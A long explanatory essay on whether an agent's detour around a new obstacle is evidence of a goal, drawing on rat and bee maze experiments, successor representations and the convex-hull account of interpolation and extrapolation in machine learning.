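# Was the obstacle new? Interpolation, extrapolation and what a detour shows about a trained system

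## The blocked-path test and why the obstacle must be new

In a blocked-path test, an experimenter closes the route that a system usually takes to some end and watches whether the system gets there another way. Physiologists ran such tests on frogs in the nineteenth century, psychologists ran them on rats in the twentieth, and researchers now run them on artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions in some environment. For example, an agent might start at the left edge of a small maze with an exit at the right edge. Two corridors lead to the exit, a straight one of six steps and a bent one of ten, and over thousands of practice runs the agent has learned to take the straight one. The experimenter then puts a wall across the straight corridor. The agent walks up to the wall, turns back and leaves by the bent corridor. A route that avoids the obstacle and reaches the same end is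 called a detour.

How strongly the detour suggests that the agent was trying to reach the exit depends on what happened in the thousands of practice runs, which nobody can see by looking at the maze. Most people who watched would reasonably infer that goal, because the agent changed its route and still reached the same end, whereas a system that ran a fixed series of moves would have kept bumping into the wall. But suppose a wall had stood in that spot in one practice run out of five. Training would then have rewarded the agent for turning round there, and a habit of "wall here, go back, take the bend" would be enough to produce the detour. The agent would have made it with or without a goal, so the detour is very weak evidence of one. If the straight corridor was open in every practice run, training never rewarded the turn, and the habit would have to come from somewhere else. The detour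 is then decent evidence of a goal, even though the two agents may move identically in the test.

Coverage is the range of situations, including obstacles, that the training data contained. A rival explanation accounts for a successful detour without attributing a goal to the system, for example by saying that it followed a stored route. The more closely the training data covers the obstacle, the more plausible the rival explanations become.

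### The fixed end and the varying means

People inferred goals from detours long before machine learning. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings move towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another way to her. James also described air bubbles that rise through water and stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog trapped there explores, swims back down and escapes under the rim. He summed up the frog's behaviour as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means to reach them, as the mark of a mind. People who test a trained agent are usually looking only for a sign of a goal, not of a mind, but the reasoning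 is the same.

James also reported that if an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left foot instead. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, argued that mere machinery could not do this, because a trigger that fires the right barrel of a shotgun does not fire the left one when the right is empty.

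The obvious reply is that a gunsmith could build a gun that does exactly that. If a frog's spinal cord already contains a second reflex for when the first fails, the switch of feet looks purposeful but is as mechanical as the first wipe. James took no position on whether these writers had reasoned well from their cases; he quoted them to show which principle they relied on. A few pages earlier, he had himself given a reason for this doubt when he observed that walking, buttoning and piano-playing can start out deliberate, become automatic with practice, and still serve the same ends. A pianist who has practised on an instrument with one dead key, for example, will play round that key without thinking.

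The contrast between Romeo and the filings is neat partly because filings do not learn, so we don't have to ask what they did before the test, as we do with frogs, rats and trained networks.

### Rats, bees and a closed alley

Tolman and Honzik built a maze in 1930 that dealt with this problem rather well. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes the layout and rebuilds it in simulation. Three paths, numbered from shortest to longest, led from a starting point to a food box, all within a rectangle of about 1.2 by 1.55 metres. Paths 1 and 2 shared a stretch, so a block at point B on that stretch closed both, while a block at point A closed only path 1.

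Throughout training, the rats ran up path 1, found it closed by block A and came back to the first junction, where they learned to prefer path 2. For the test, the experimenters removed block A and put block B, which the rats had never met, further along path 1. The rats ran up path 1 as usual, found it closed and came back to the junction, where they chose path 3 more often than path 2. Tolman and Honzik called this "insight".

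The design is strong because the habit learned in training fails in the test. In the simulated version of the protocol, training includes ten runs a day with block A for thirteen days, so an animal rehearses "closed, go back, take path 2" about 130 times. If it does this in the test, it runs into block B again. Memorising the three paths as separate lists of turns would not help either, because the lists don't record that paths 1 and 2 run through the same place. Martinet and colleagues contrast such route memories with a topological map, a network of places and the connections between them, from which an animal can work out that one block closes both paths.

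Only the position of the block, and what that position implied for path 2, was new in the test. The rats already knew about blocks and about turning back. They also knew path 3, at least in the simulated protocol, which begins by forcing each animal once through every path. The novelty was narrow, but it matters because habit and inference lead to different alleys when the block is in the new position.

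The obstacle's novelty also wears off quickly. The simulated test has seven runs, and block B is new only on the first. An animal that tries path 2 once, fails and then switches to path 3 has learned from a mistake, which is not what Tolman and Honzik meant by insight. A total over all seven runs mixes insight with learning from mistakes.

The 40 simulated rats reproduced the choices of the real ones, and they did so by planning, which means forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences before acting. In the model, a signal spreads backwards from the food through the learned network of places, a block stops the signal, and the animal follows the shortest path that is still open. This shows that planning is enough to produce the behaviour, but not whether the rats of 1930 planned. When Martinet and colleagues enlarged the maze fourfold and removed one population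 of simulated neurons, the simulated rats no longer showed a significant preference between paths 2 and 3. The same search was still running, but the signal faded into noise before it reached the junction. A failed detour is therefore not good evidence that a system has no goal or cannot plan.

Tolman's better-known experiment has fared worse. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to reach food along a winding path, then closed that path and offered 18 new ones in a fan, one of which led almost directly to where the food had been. Of 53 rats, 19 chose that one. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews the 13 published studies that used this design, including the original. Across 47 experiments, the animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17%, favoured paths next to the one they had trained on in 32%, and had no preference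 in 26%. The human participants who did take the shortcut were steering largely by a visible cue. In the original experiment, no rat chose a path before it had gone round the edge of the central table at least once and tried more than one other path. The rats took three and a half minutes on average, so they had some time to learn about the new layout before anyone recorded a choice.

This suggests being cautious about conclusions drawn from a single famous detour. It doesn't refute the 1930 result, which came from a different maze with a different logic.

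The most thorough sceptic about such experiments was Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*. A cognitive map, in the sense Bennett took from Tolman and from O'Keefe and Nadel, is a memory of landmarks powerful enough to let an animal take a shortcut that it has never taken before. Bennett argued that nobody had shown any animal to have one, because three simpler explanations were always available:

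- The animal may have travelled the supposedly new route already, when nobody was looking.
- It may be using path integration, which means keeping a running total of its own distances and turns. This gives a direct line back without any memory of landmarks.
- It may recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle and walk towards it.

Honeybees were the leading example. Gould reported in 1986 that bees trained to forage at the two tips of a V could fly directly from one tip to the other. Other groups either failed to repeat this or succeeded only when prominent landmarks were visible across the V. A bee that sees a familiar landmark near the other tip can fly towards it and then find the food in its usual way. Bennett reviewed the claims for insects, birds, rodents, primates and humans and found none that had ruled out all three explanations.

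Someone who finds this standard severe can still accept the point about evidence. The first explanation is the coverage problem, because a shortcut is not new if the animal has flown it before. The third is more troublesome because the route is new, but the animal finds it by following an old rule, "go towards that landmark". An experimenter who checks only whether the path is new will miss this.

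Finding out where a wild animal has been is hard, as Bennett acknowledged, but possible. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, discusses a study by Harten and colleagues, who tracked fruit bats from their first flight and found that they took novel shortcuts both within their home ranges and from outside them. A complete flight record answers the objection that a bat may have taken the route before, but it cannot by itself show which hill or tree the bat was steering by.

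With a trained agent, the developer may have the equivalent of that flight record on disk. This is a great advantage, but it does not settle whether the obstacle was new, because someone still has to decide what counts as the same obstacle. Hardly any two mazes are identical in every cell, so if only an exact copy counts as familiar, nearly every maze is new.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

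"Outside the training data" usually means outside the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose we describe each maze by one number, the distance from the start to the wall, and training included walls at 2, 5 and 9 steps. The convex hull is then every distance from 2 to 9. A wall at 4 steps never occurred in training but lies inside the hull, because 4 is one third of 2 plus two thirds of 5. A wall at 12 steps lies outside, because no weighted average of 2, 5 and 9 equals 12.

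In general, the convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the training points (a set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays within it). A point x belongs to it if

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the training points, no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1. For two dimensions, Ruis (2021), in a blog post titled *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, uses four training points at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The hull is the square with its interior. The point (1.5, 1.5) is inside and (2.5, 2) is outside.

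In two dimensions, unlike in one, a point can fall outside the hull even if each of its coordinates appeared in training. If the training points are (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3), the hull is a triangle and (3, 3) falls outside it. Training contained a 3 in each position, but never in both at once. Each extra dimension adds more combinations that training can miss.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as the case where a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, boundary included, and extrapolation as the case where it lies outside. Ruis explains the paper in a post of the same name.

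Machine learning researchers also use "interpolation" in a sense that is easy to confuse with the geometric one. They say that a model interpolates, or is in the interpolation regime, when it fits its training data with zero error, like a curve that passes through every dot on a graph. The geometric sense is the relevant one for deciding whether an obstacle was new, because it describes where a new point lies relative to the training data. One can apply it before training any model. A network can reproduce the correct move in every training maze, and so interpolate in the zero-error sense, while every test maze is a case of extrapolation in the geometric sense.

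Unfortunately, it gives the same answer almost every time. Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, and any realistic amount of data, a new point practically never falls inside the hull. For mazes, this can be shown without probability theory. A maze on a ten-by-ten grid can be written as a list of 100 numbers, with 1 for a wall and 0 for an open cell. If a new maze is a weighted average of training mazes, every training maze with a positive weight must have a 1 wherever the new maze has a 1, or the average there would be below 1. They must also all have a 0 wherever it has a 0, or the average there would be above 0. So every training maze in the average must be identical to the new one. The hull therefore contains no maze made up only of 0s and 1s except the training mazes, however many there are.

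This is why the hull fails as a test of novelty. The agent described earlier had a wall across the straight corridor in one training run out of five. If we present the same wall but change one irrelevant cell in a far corner, giving a maze that never occurred in training, the maze falls outside the hull. A maze with a wall across a corridor that was open in every training run also falls outside it. Both mazes are "outside the training data", so that description cannot distinguish the practised detour from the one that might be evidence of a goal.

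Novelty still matters, because the rats' choice of path 3 was interesting only given that they had practised something else. But the tester needs a better account of what makes an obstacle new, and could base it on one of three comparisons. The tester could compare inputs, the pixels, words or numbers that the system receives, using a finer measure than whether they fall inside or outside the hull. The tester could also compare internal representations, the vectors of activations that a network computes from its inputs, and count an obstacle as familiar if the network encodes it much as it encoded obstacles in training. Or the tester could compare task structure, meaning the start, goal, layout and rules apart from how they are displayed, and check whether any training task required the same detour.

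## Choosing the explanation that a detour should rule out

A tester who compares inputs, representations or task structures first has to decide which explanation of the detour the comparison should help rule out. Suppose an agent that has practised in mazes with grey walls meets a blue wall across its usual corridor and takes a detour. One rival explanation is that the agent repeats whatever it did when it last received exactly these pixels. The blue wall is new relative to that explanation, because no stored picture matches it. Another is that the agent turns round whenever something solid is in front of it. Relative to that explanation, a blue wall is as familiar as a grey one. There is therefore little point in asking whether the wall is new in itself.

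Whether an obstacle is new therefore depends on the rival explanation being tested. The obstacle is new if that explanation, combined with the system's training, predicts that the system will fail on it. Success then counts against the rival. If the rival also predicts success, the detour can't help us choose between the explanations, however strange the obstacle looks. The moved block in Tolman and Honzik's maze was new in this sense because the rats' practised habit would have led them straight into it.

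A rival explanation is worth testing only if it excludes some possible results. "It has probably seen something similar" is compatible with all of them, so no obstacle could be new relative to it. The rival should also be the strongest one that the training makes plausible. It is easy to rule out a weak one, for example by showing that an agent is not replaying a fixed list of moves when nobody thought it was.

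### Five mechanisms on one small map

A delivery robot works in a town with six places: S, A, B, C, D and G. It can get from S to G by two routes, one through A and B and the other through C and D. Each street takes one minute, except that B to G takes two and D to G takes three. The route through A therefore takes four minutes and the route through C takes five, so a well-trained robot sets off towards A.

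We can change the town by closing the street between B and G, by opening a one-minute lane from D to G (which cuts the route through C to three minutes), or by moving the goal from G to D. After any of these changes, the right first move from S is towards C.

The robot needs to discover the change before we test it from S. Otherwise even a perfect planner will walk to B first, because it can't plan around a closure it hasn't encountered. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated mazes like Tolman's in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. In the detour version, they repeatedly placed the agent next to a new barrier, let it try to get through, and then tested what it would do from the start. We can likewise carry the robot to the place where something changed, let it discover the change, and carry it back to S.

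In the **stored route** explanation, the robot has memorised a list of moves: to A, to B, to G. With the last street closed, it walks to B and gets stuck. It never uses the new lane, and when the goal moves to D it still goes to G. If it had also memorised the route through C and learned to switch lists after a collision, it would get round the closure. To rule this explanation out, a tester has to know which routes the robot has practised.

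**Cached policy.** A cached policy is a learned rule that gives an action for each situation without working out consequences at the time of acting. Here it has one entry per place: at S go to A, at A go to B, at B go to G, at C go to D, at D go to G. This is more flexible than a list, because the robot will still reach G if we put it down at C. But when the robot discovers the closure at B, only the entry for B changes. From S it walks to A and on to B, turns back to A, and then follows the entry for A to B again. The new lane and the moved goal change only the entry for D, which the robot doesn't use on a trip that starts towards A. Model-free learning produces such a policy by trial and error, without learning how the environment works. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) notes that model-free learners need to relearn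 their policy when the environment's dynamics change.

However, the same kind of policy can make a perfect detour if the robot can see from S that the street at B is closed. "At S, with B closed" is then a different situation from "at S", and the policy may have an entry for it from training.

**Successor representation.** This is a table of which places tend to follow which. For each pair of places s and s′, it holds the time that the robot can expect to spend at s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less:

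M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₜ is the robot's position after t minutes, and 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if that position is s′ and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and E is the average over what may happen if the robot behaves as it usually does. The robot keeps the rewards in a separate list, R, and combines the two to get the value of a place:

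V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all places s′.

With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at G, the value of A is M(A, G) = 0.9³, or about 0.73, because A is three minutes from G. The value of C is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At S the robot compares the values of its two neighbours and goes to A.

Now the street from B to G is closed. As the robot bumps into the closure, B's entry for G falls towards zero. But the robot updates a row of the table only when it leaves that row's place, so A's entry stays at 0.73. That number depends on the street from B to G, but the table doesn't record which streets it depends on. Back at S, the robot compares 0.73 with 0.66 and heads for the closed street. The new lane causes the same kind of mistake. D's entry for G rises to 0.9, but C's stays at 0.66 when it should be 0.81, so the robot still goes to A.

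The result is different when the goal moves from G to D. The reward list now has a 1 at D and a 0 at G. Earlier trips through A never passed D, so M(A, D) is 0, whereas M(C, D) is 0.9. The robot therefore turns towards C on its first attempt, although nobody has rewarded it for going there.

Russek and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations. An agent with a stored successor table took the shortest path to a newly rewarded place at once, but it walked up to a new barrier. They report that no parameter settings would let it pass the detour test. The failure comes from storing the table, and they describe two ways around it. The agent can keep a record of single steps and rebuild the table before each choice, or it can update the table by replaying remembered steps between trips. If a tester gives a system time to replay, it could therefore pass the detour test with a stored table.

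A **layout-to-route rule** takes the whole visible map as input, with open streets, closed streets and the goal marked, and produces a route. A network could learn it from thousands of different towns. A closure requires no relearning because it is part of a new input. Whether the route is right depends on the training towns. If some of them had closures near the goal, the robot will probably turn towards C. If the goal was in the same corner of every training town, a rule that ignored the goal marker would have worked in all of them, and the robot may well go to G after the goal has moved to D.

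**Planning with a learned model.** The robot stores where each move leads and chains these facts when it has to choose. The closure removes one fact and the new lane adds one. Moving the goal changes only the destination, not the stored facts. In all three cases the robot works out a new route and goes to C.

The table gives each mechanism's prediction for the first trip from S after the robot discovers the change. The prediction for the layout-to-route rule assumes that the robot receives an up-to-date map.

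| Mechanism | Street B–G closes | Lane D–G opens | Goal moves to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | Walks to B and gets stuck | Keeps to the old route | Goes to G |
| Cached policy | Goes back and forth between A and B | Keeps to the old route | Goes to G |
| Successor representation | Heads for A; tries C only after failures | Keeps to the old route | Goes to D through C |
| Layout-to-route rule | Goes through C if training covered such closures | Goes through C if training covered such shortcuts | Goes to D if the goal varied in training |
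| Planning | Goes through C | Goes through C | Goes to D through C |

Moving the goal distinguishes a successor representation from a cached policy, but not from planning. If the robot adapts, the experimenter has ruled out a cached policy but can't conclude that the robot plans, because a robot with a successor representation would adapt too.

The new lane is in some ways a better test than the closure, although detour experiments get more attention. A robot that keeps hitting a closed street will eventually learn from its failures and try the other side, and a tester who records only whether it arrived will count this as a successful detour. With the new lane, a robot that never visits C gets no hint that a shortcut has opened there, so it can keep taking the longer route indefinitely.

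C is the right answer in all three columns of the table, so a robot that tried the other side whenever anything changed would get full marks. A careful tester would therefore also add a change that leaves A as the right choice, such as closing the street between C and D.

The five mechanisms are not the only possible ones. Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, simulated agents that look for food on a grid where some of the barriers move every day. One simple agent has something like a sense of smell, which indicates which moves bring it closer to the food. If it only follows the smell, it gets stuck in dead ends, but if it also makes some random moves, it can get out by chance. It gets round barriers without a map or any memory of the food's location. The number of steps it takes distinguishes it from agents that plan. On larger and harder grids,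 agents that built maps and planned on them could reach the food in less than a twentieth of the steps, provided that the barriers did not change too fast and the agents did not lose track of their own position too badly.

### How people revise their choices

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues tested these predictions on people rather than simulated robots, using sequences of pictures in place of streets.

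Participants in the first experiment learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and said which starting picture they preferred. The experimenters then showed them only the middle and final pictures, with one of two changes. In some games they swapped the rewards at the ends of the sequences, which is like moving the goal. In others they swapped which final picture followed which middle picture, which is like closing two streets and opening two new ones. Either change made the other starting picture the better choice. Participants did not see the starting pictures again until the experimenters asked again which one they preferred, so they could not have learned the answer by trial and error. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) explains that researchers had traditionally taken success after either change as a sign of model-based learning, which is roughly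 what this section calls planning with a learned model.

A learner that relies on cached values for the starting pictures would show no revision after either the rewards or the links are swapped, while one that plans would show equal revision after both changes. A learner that uses a stored successor table would show revision after the rewards are swapped but not after the links are.

The 58 participants in the analysis fitted none of these exactly. They revised their preferences after both changes, but more after swapped rewards than after swapped links (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). Even after swapped links, they revised far more than in control games where nothing had changed (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). They also took longer to answer after swapped links. A model that mixed planning with a successor table fitted the results best.

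The second experiment tested whether people simply find new links harder to learn than new rewards. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and in one extra condition a large new reward changed the best move in a middle room. Participants had only a reward to learn about, but a stored successor table would still mislead them in the first room, because it would reflect where they used to end up rather than where they would go now. Of 115 people recruited, the researchers excluded 27 who had not learned the original task. The reported contrasts imply that, compared with changed rewards, the odds of correctly switching the first move were about 45% as high after changed links and about 52% as high in the extra condition. The changed-links and extra conditions did not differ significantly. If learning links were the whole difficulty, the extra condition should have resembled the changed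 rewards instead.

This is good evidence that changing rewards and changing links can separate mechanisms that look alike in ordinary behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how any one participant chose, since the averages would look much the same if some participants planned and others relied on stored predictions. It doesn't test the layout-to-route rule, because the participants had no map to read a route from.

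### The case for coverage

The best argument for taking that rule seriously comes from Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), who discuss faces and language rather than mazes in *Direct-fit to nature*. They argue that brains and artificial neural networks both work by "direct fit", adjusting an enormous number of connections until their outputs match an enormous number of examples. If the examples cover the world densely and widely enough, a network can handle new cases by relating them to similar old ones. It does not need the rule that generated the examples, so success on new cases is no sign that it has found that generating rule.

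Their simplest demonstration uses a sine wave. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units each on 10,000 points from the wave, all with x between −5 and 5, and then tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions were as good as the true formula's inside the training range but bore little relation to the wave outside it, so the network had fit one stretch of the curve without learning anything that would let it continue the curve.

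They then replaced the wave beyond that range with an arbitrary curve produced by a random walk, and trained the same network on 30,000 points from the whole range. It predicted new points on the random curve accurately too. This result is more telling because the curve had no simple rule for the network to learn, so training points covering the range were enough for accurate prediction.

Hasson and colleagues call the region that training covers the "interpolation zone". When the input is a single number, as it is here, this zone matches the convex hull. For richer inputs, they use "interpolation" more loosely, to mean prediction from similar past examples in a network's embedding space. Balestriero and colleagues' finding that new points almost never fall inside the hull therefore does not refute their account. One of Hasson and colleagues' examples is a face-recognition network trained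 on 200 million images of 8 million people, which also recognises people outside that set. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) concludes from simulations that direct fit is a viable way to learn to see.

The argument also applies to the robot's town. The town has six streets, each open or closed, which makes 64 layouts. There are 30 ways to choose a start and a different goal, so there are 1,920 problems in all. A robot trained on all of them could look up each answer. It would make flawless detours, find every shortcut and follow the goal wherever we moved it, and no test confined to this town could distinguish it from a planner.

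Hasson and colleagues give five conditions for direct fit to work: the world must have a stable structure, the examples must sample it densely and widely, the network must have room for a high-dimensional encoding, training must use the right objective, and something must keep the network from fitting noise. They also accept that such a network fails outside its interpolation zone, as theirs did with the sine wave. Because direct fit predicts failure somewhere, it is a proper rival explanation. But if nobody can say where the zone ends for a particular system, direct fit can explain any result, and it is no better than saying "it has probably seen something similar".

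Similar training examples are also a less reliable guide for mazes than for faces. A slightly altered photograph of a face usually still shows the same person, but closing one cell of a maze can change the best first move from left to right. Copying the answer from the most similar training maze may then give the wrong move. Training can't cover every maze either, because a ten-by-ten grid has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible arrangements of walls.

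A defender of direct fit could answer that the network need not compare mazes cell by cell. It might learn an encoding that places mazes with the same solution close together, and compare new mazes with old ones in that encoding. This is possible, but to place mazes that way reliably, the network would already have to do most of the computation needed to solve them. Saying that it only compared the maze with similar ones would then differ little from saying that it worked out the route.

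A more practical objection to direct fit is that the world changes faster than anyone can sample it. Madani and colleagues describe extensive simulation and pretraining as attempts to train for "all possibilities", and say that real-world demands often limit their success. That may be right, but their experiments are only weak evidence against direct fit, because they compare mapping agents with simple ones such as the smell-follower, not with a network trained on millions of layouts.

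The most serious reply is that fitting describes how a network was produced but doesn't settle what it does now. Evolution is also a blind process of fitting, and it produced animals that plan. Training could likewise produce a network that searches for routes, if searching earned the rewards. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) report such a case in a puzzle-solving network, whose search they partly read from its internal activity.

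### A rule that is right on every layout

Suppose a network gives the right route on every ten-by-ten maze that anyone tries. It must be computing each route from the layout rather than looking it up, because no memory could hold the routes for all such mazes. There is more than one way to compute a route.

It might spread a signal outwards from the goal, as Martinet and colleagues' simulated rats did, which counts as planning. Or it might fill in dead ends by treating every open cell with only one open neighbour, other than the start and the goal, as a wall, and repeating this until nothing changes. In a maze without loops, the cells that remain are the route. This method gives the same answer as the spreading signal in every such maze, without ever proposing a course of action or predicting where one would lead.

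Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They do not require an explicit model of the world, so a layout-to-route rule could qualify if the network carries out those steps internally. The last two rows of the table would then describe the same system. But all three requirements concern what happens between input and action, so two networks can make identical moves even if they differ on these requirements.

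The system's mistakes can still help distinguish the two explanations. A system that relies on similar examples should do worse on unusual layouts, whereas one that searches only a limited number of steps ahead should do worse on long detours, even ordinary-looking ones. If the system makes no mistakes, closing more corridors will not distinguish them. This doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to predict whether the system will get round the next wall, since both explanations predict that it will, but a tester who wants to know whether it plans has to examine its internal workings.

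## Measuring novelty in the space of inputs

A tester who has the training data can compare a blocked maze with it without examining the network's internals. This requires a way to measure how far one input lies from a set of others. The best-known way is to check whether the input falls inside the set's convex hull, but this is a poor measure because new points practically never do. Balestriero and colleagues are right about this, although the theorem they cite seems to be about something else.

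### Why new points fall outside

Balestriero and colleagues disputed the beliefs that trained networks succeed because they interpolate well and that interpolation is common across tasks and datasets. In their simulations, they drew random training points and one more point from the same distribution, then checked whether the new point fell inside the hull of the others. They estimated each probability from 500,000 trials. Ruis, who reproduced the simulations, reports that with points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in two dimensions, about 10 training points give the new one a 50% chance of falling inside. In seven dimensions it takes about 250, so the number needed nearly doubles with each added dimension.

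Real data vary in fewer ways than their format allows, but this does not by itself reduce the number of points required. If we photograph a chair on a turntable, each picture may have a million pixels, but a single number, the angle of the turntable, determines all of them, so the pictures have an intrinsic dimension of 1. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether a low intrinsic dimension helps by drawing points from a curve that winds through several dimensions. The required number of points still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions that the curve wound through. When they placed a flat four-dimensional cloud of points in spaces with more dimensions, the extra dimensions made no difference. The required number therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, where "flat" means a line, a plane or their equivalent in more dimensions.

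A circle shows how the two can differ. One number, the angle, fixes a point on a circle, but the smallest flat space that contains the circle is a plane. The hull of any finite sample of points on the circle is a polygon with its corners at those points, so any other point on the circle lies outside the hull, even though the space has only two dimensions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a similar case to warn about hulls. If a small share ε of the distribution lies inside the circle and the rest lies on it, the hull of any finite sample covers at most ε of the distribution.

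The simulations stop at seven dimensions, so they give little support to a claim about hundreds. The image results are better evidence. Balestriero and colleagues took three standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs), and measured what share of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. They varied the number of dimensions by either cutting out central patches of different sizes or blurring and shrinking the whole picture. The share inside fell exponentially as the dimensions increased, and was negligible well before the pictures reached full size. The largest versions they tried had 147 dimensions, which is 19% of an MNIST image and less than 1% of an ImageNet one. They report a similar result for the internal representations of an image network.

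These test images came from the same sources as the training images, and good image networks classify most of them correctly. Image classifiers therefore routinely succeed outside the hull. A report that an agent made a detour "outside the convex hull of its training data" describes something that is also true of a digit classifier labeling ordinary test images.

### The theorem and the right threshold

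Balestriero and colleagues also cite a theorem they attribute to Bárány and Füredi (1988). As they state it, if we draw N points uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull tends to 1 when N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 when N is below it.

Bárány and Füredi's threshold appears to concern a different event, in which none of the N points lies inside the convex hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues hint at this. They say that Buchta had conjectured the result, and the theorem of his that they quote beside it is about points that all lie outside one another's hull. A rough estimate shows that the difference matters a great deal.

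Suppose a new point lies at distance r from the centre of a ball of radius 1. A flat cut through that point, at right angles to the line from the centre, separates a cap from the rest of the ball. If the cap contains no training points, they all lie on the other side of the cut, so their convex hull can't contain the new point. The cap takes up roughly (1 − r²)^(d/2) of the ball's volume, so we need about 1/(1 − r²)^(d/2) training points to expect one in the cap.

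In high dimensions, nearly all of a unit ball's volume lies just under its surface. The share within distance r of the centre is r^d, so in 100 dimensions only about 0.003% of the volume lies within 0.9 of the centre. For a typical new point, r² is about 1 − 2/d. The cap's share is then about (2/d)^(d/2), so the required number of training points is about (d/2)^(d/2), or roughly d^(d/2).

The same estimate explains where 2^(d/2) comes from. Among N points, the most central one lies at a distance r from the centre given roughly by N · r^d = 1. Its cap starts to contain other points when N · (1 − r²)^(d/2) = 1. Both equations hold when r² = 1/2 and N = 2^(d/2). At that size, the hull begins to contain a few unusually central points, but almost every new point still lands outside it.

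Research on random polytopes (the hulls of randomly drawn points) confirms the larger number. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, prove that the hull of (d/2x)^(d/2) points drawn uniformly from a ball fills a share of the ball that tends to e^(−x) as d grows, for any fixed x above 0. That share is also the chance that a new uniform point falls inside the hull, so an even chance corresponds to x of about 0.69. They credit Bárány and Füredi with showing earlier, in work on approximating a ball with polytopes, that the transition requires at least d^(d/2) points.

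The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion. In 100 dimensions, their stated threshold is about 11 trillion points, which is large but conceivable. For a new point to have an even chance of falling inside the convex hull, the sample would need more than 10^90 points, which is more mazes than anyone will ever collect.

The ball requires especially many points, though. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) contrasts it with the cube, where an exponential number of points is enough for the hull to capture the volume. This might seem to help people who test agents in mazes, because a maze made of open and walled cells is a corner of a cube.

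### All the mazes but one

A five-by-five grid of open or walled cells has 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible layouts. Each is a list of 25 zeros and ones, and therefore a corner of a cube in 25 dimensions. (Many layouts have no route from start to goal, but this doesn't affect the geometry.) If an agent trains on all the layouts except one, the remaining layout is still outside the hull of the training layouts, as any new maze of open and walled cells would be.

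Yet 25 of the training layouts differ from the missing layout by a single cell. The nearest point of the hull is the average of those 25. Each cell is wrong in exactly one of them, so in the average each cell is off by 1/25. The distance is therefore √(25 × (1/25)²) = 1/√25 = 0.2. Training could hardly be more thorough, but the hull test gives the same result as it would for an agent trained on three mazes.

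The hull of a set of maze layouts can fill almost the whole cube without containing a single new layout. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid showed in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* that, when d is large, about 1.213^d randomly chosen corners are enough for the hull to fill nearly all of a cube in d dimensions. For 25 cells the formula gives only 125 layouts, though it is exact only in the limit. But the volume of the cube consists of points such as "0.4 of a wall here, 0.7 of a wall there", and none of these is a maze.

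The same happens with text coded one symbol at a time. The usual coding gives each position a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, 1 for the symbol that occurs there and 0 for the others. Texts, like mazes, are then lists of zeros and ones, so a thousand-character instruction that differs from a training text by one comma is outside the hull.

For inputs like these, being outside the hull means only that the input is not an exact copy of a training example. A tester can check that with less computation by searching the training data for duplicates.

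### How far outside

Measuring an input's distance from the hull gives more information than checking only whether it lies inside. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured this distance for test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR. An optimisation procedure found the weighted average of training images closest to each test image. Every test image in both datasets lay outside the hull.

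Each CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull. Two training images are 4,838 units apart on average, with the closest pair 701 apart and the most distant 13,621. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation, too large to dismiss as noise but still within the scope of the training set.

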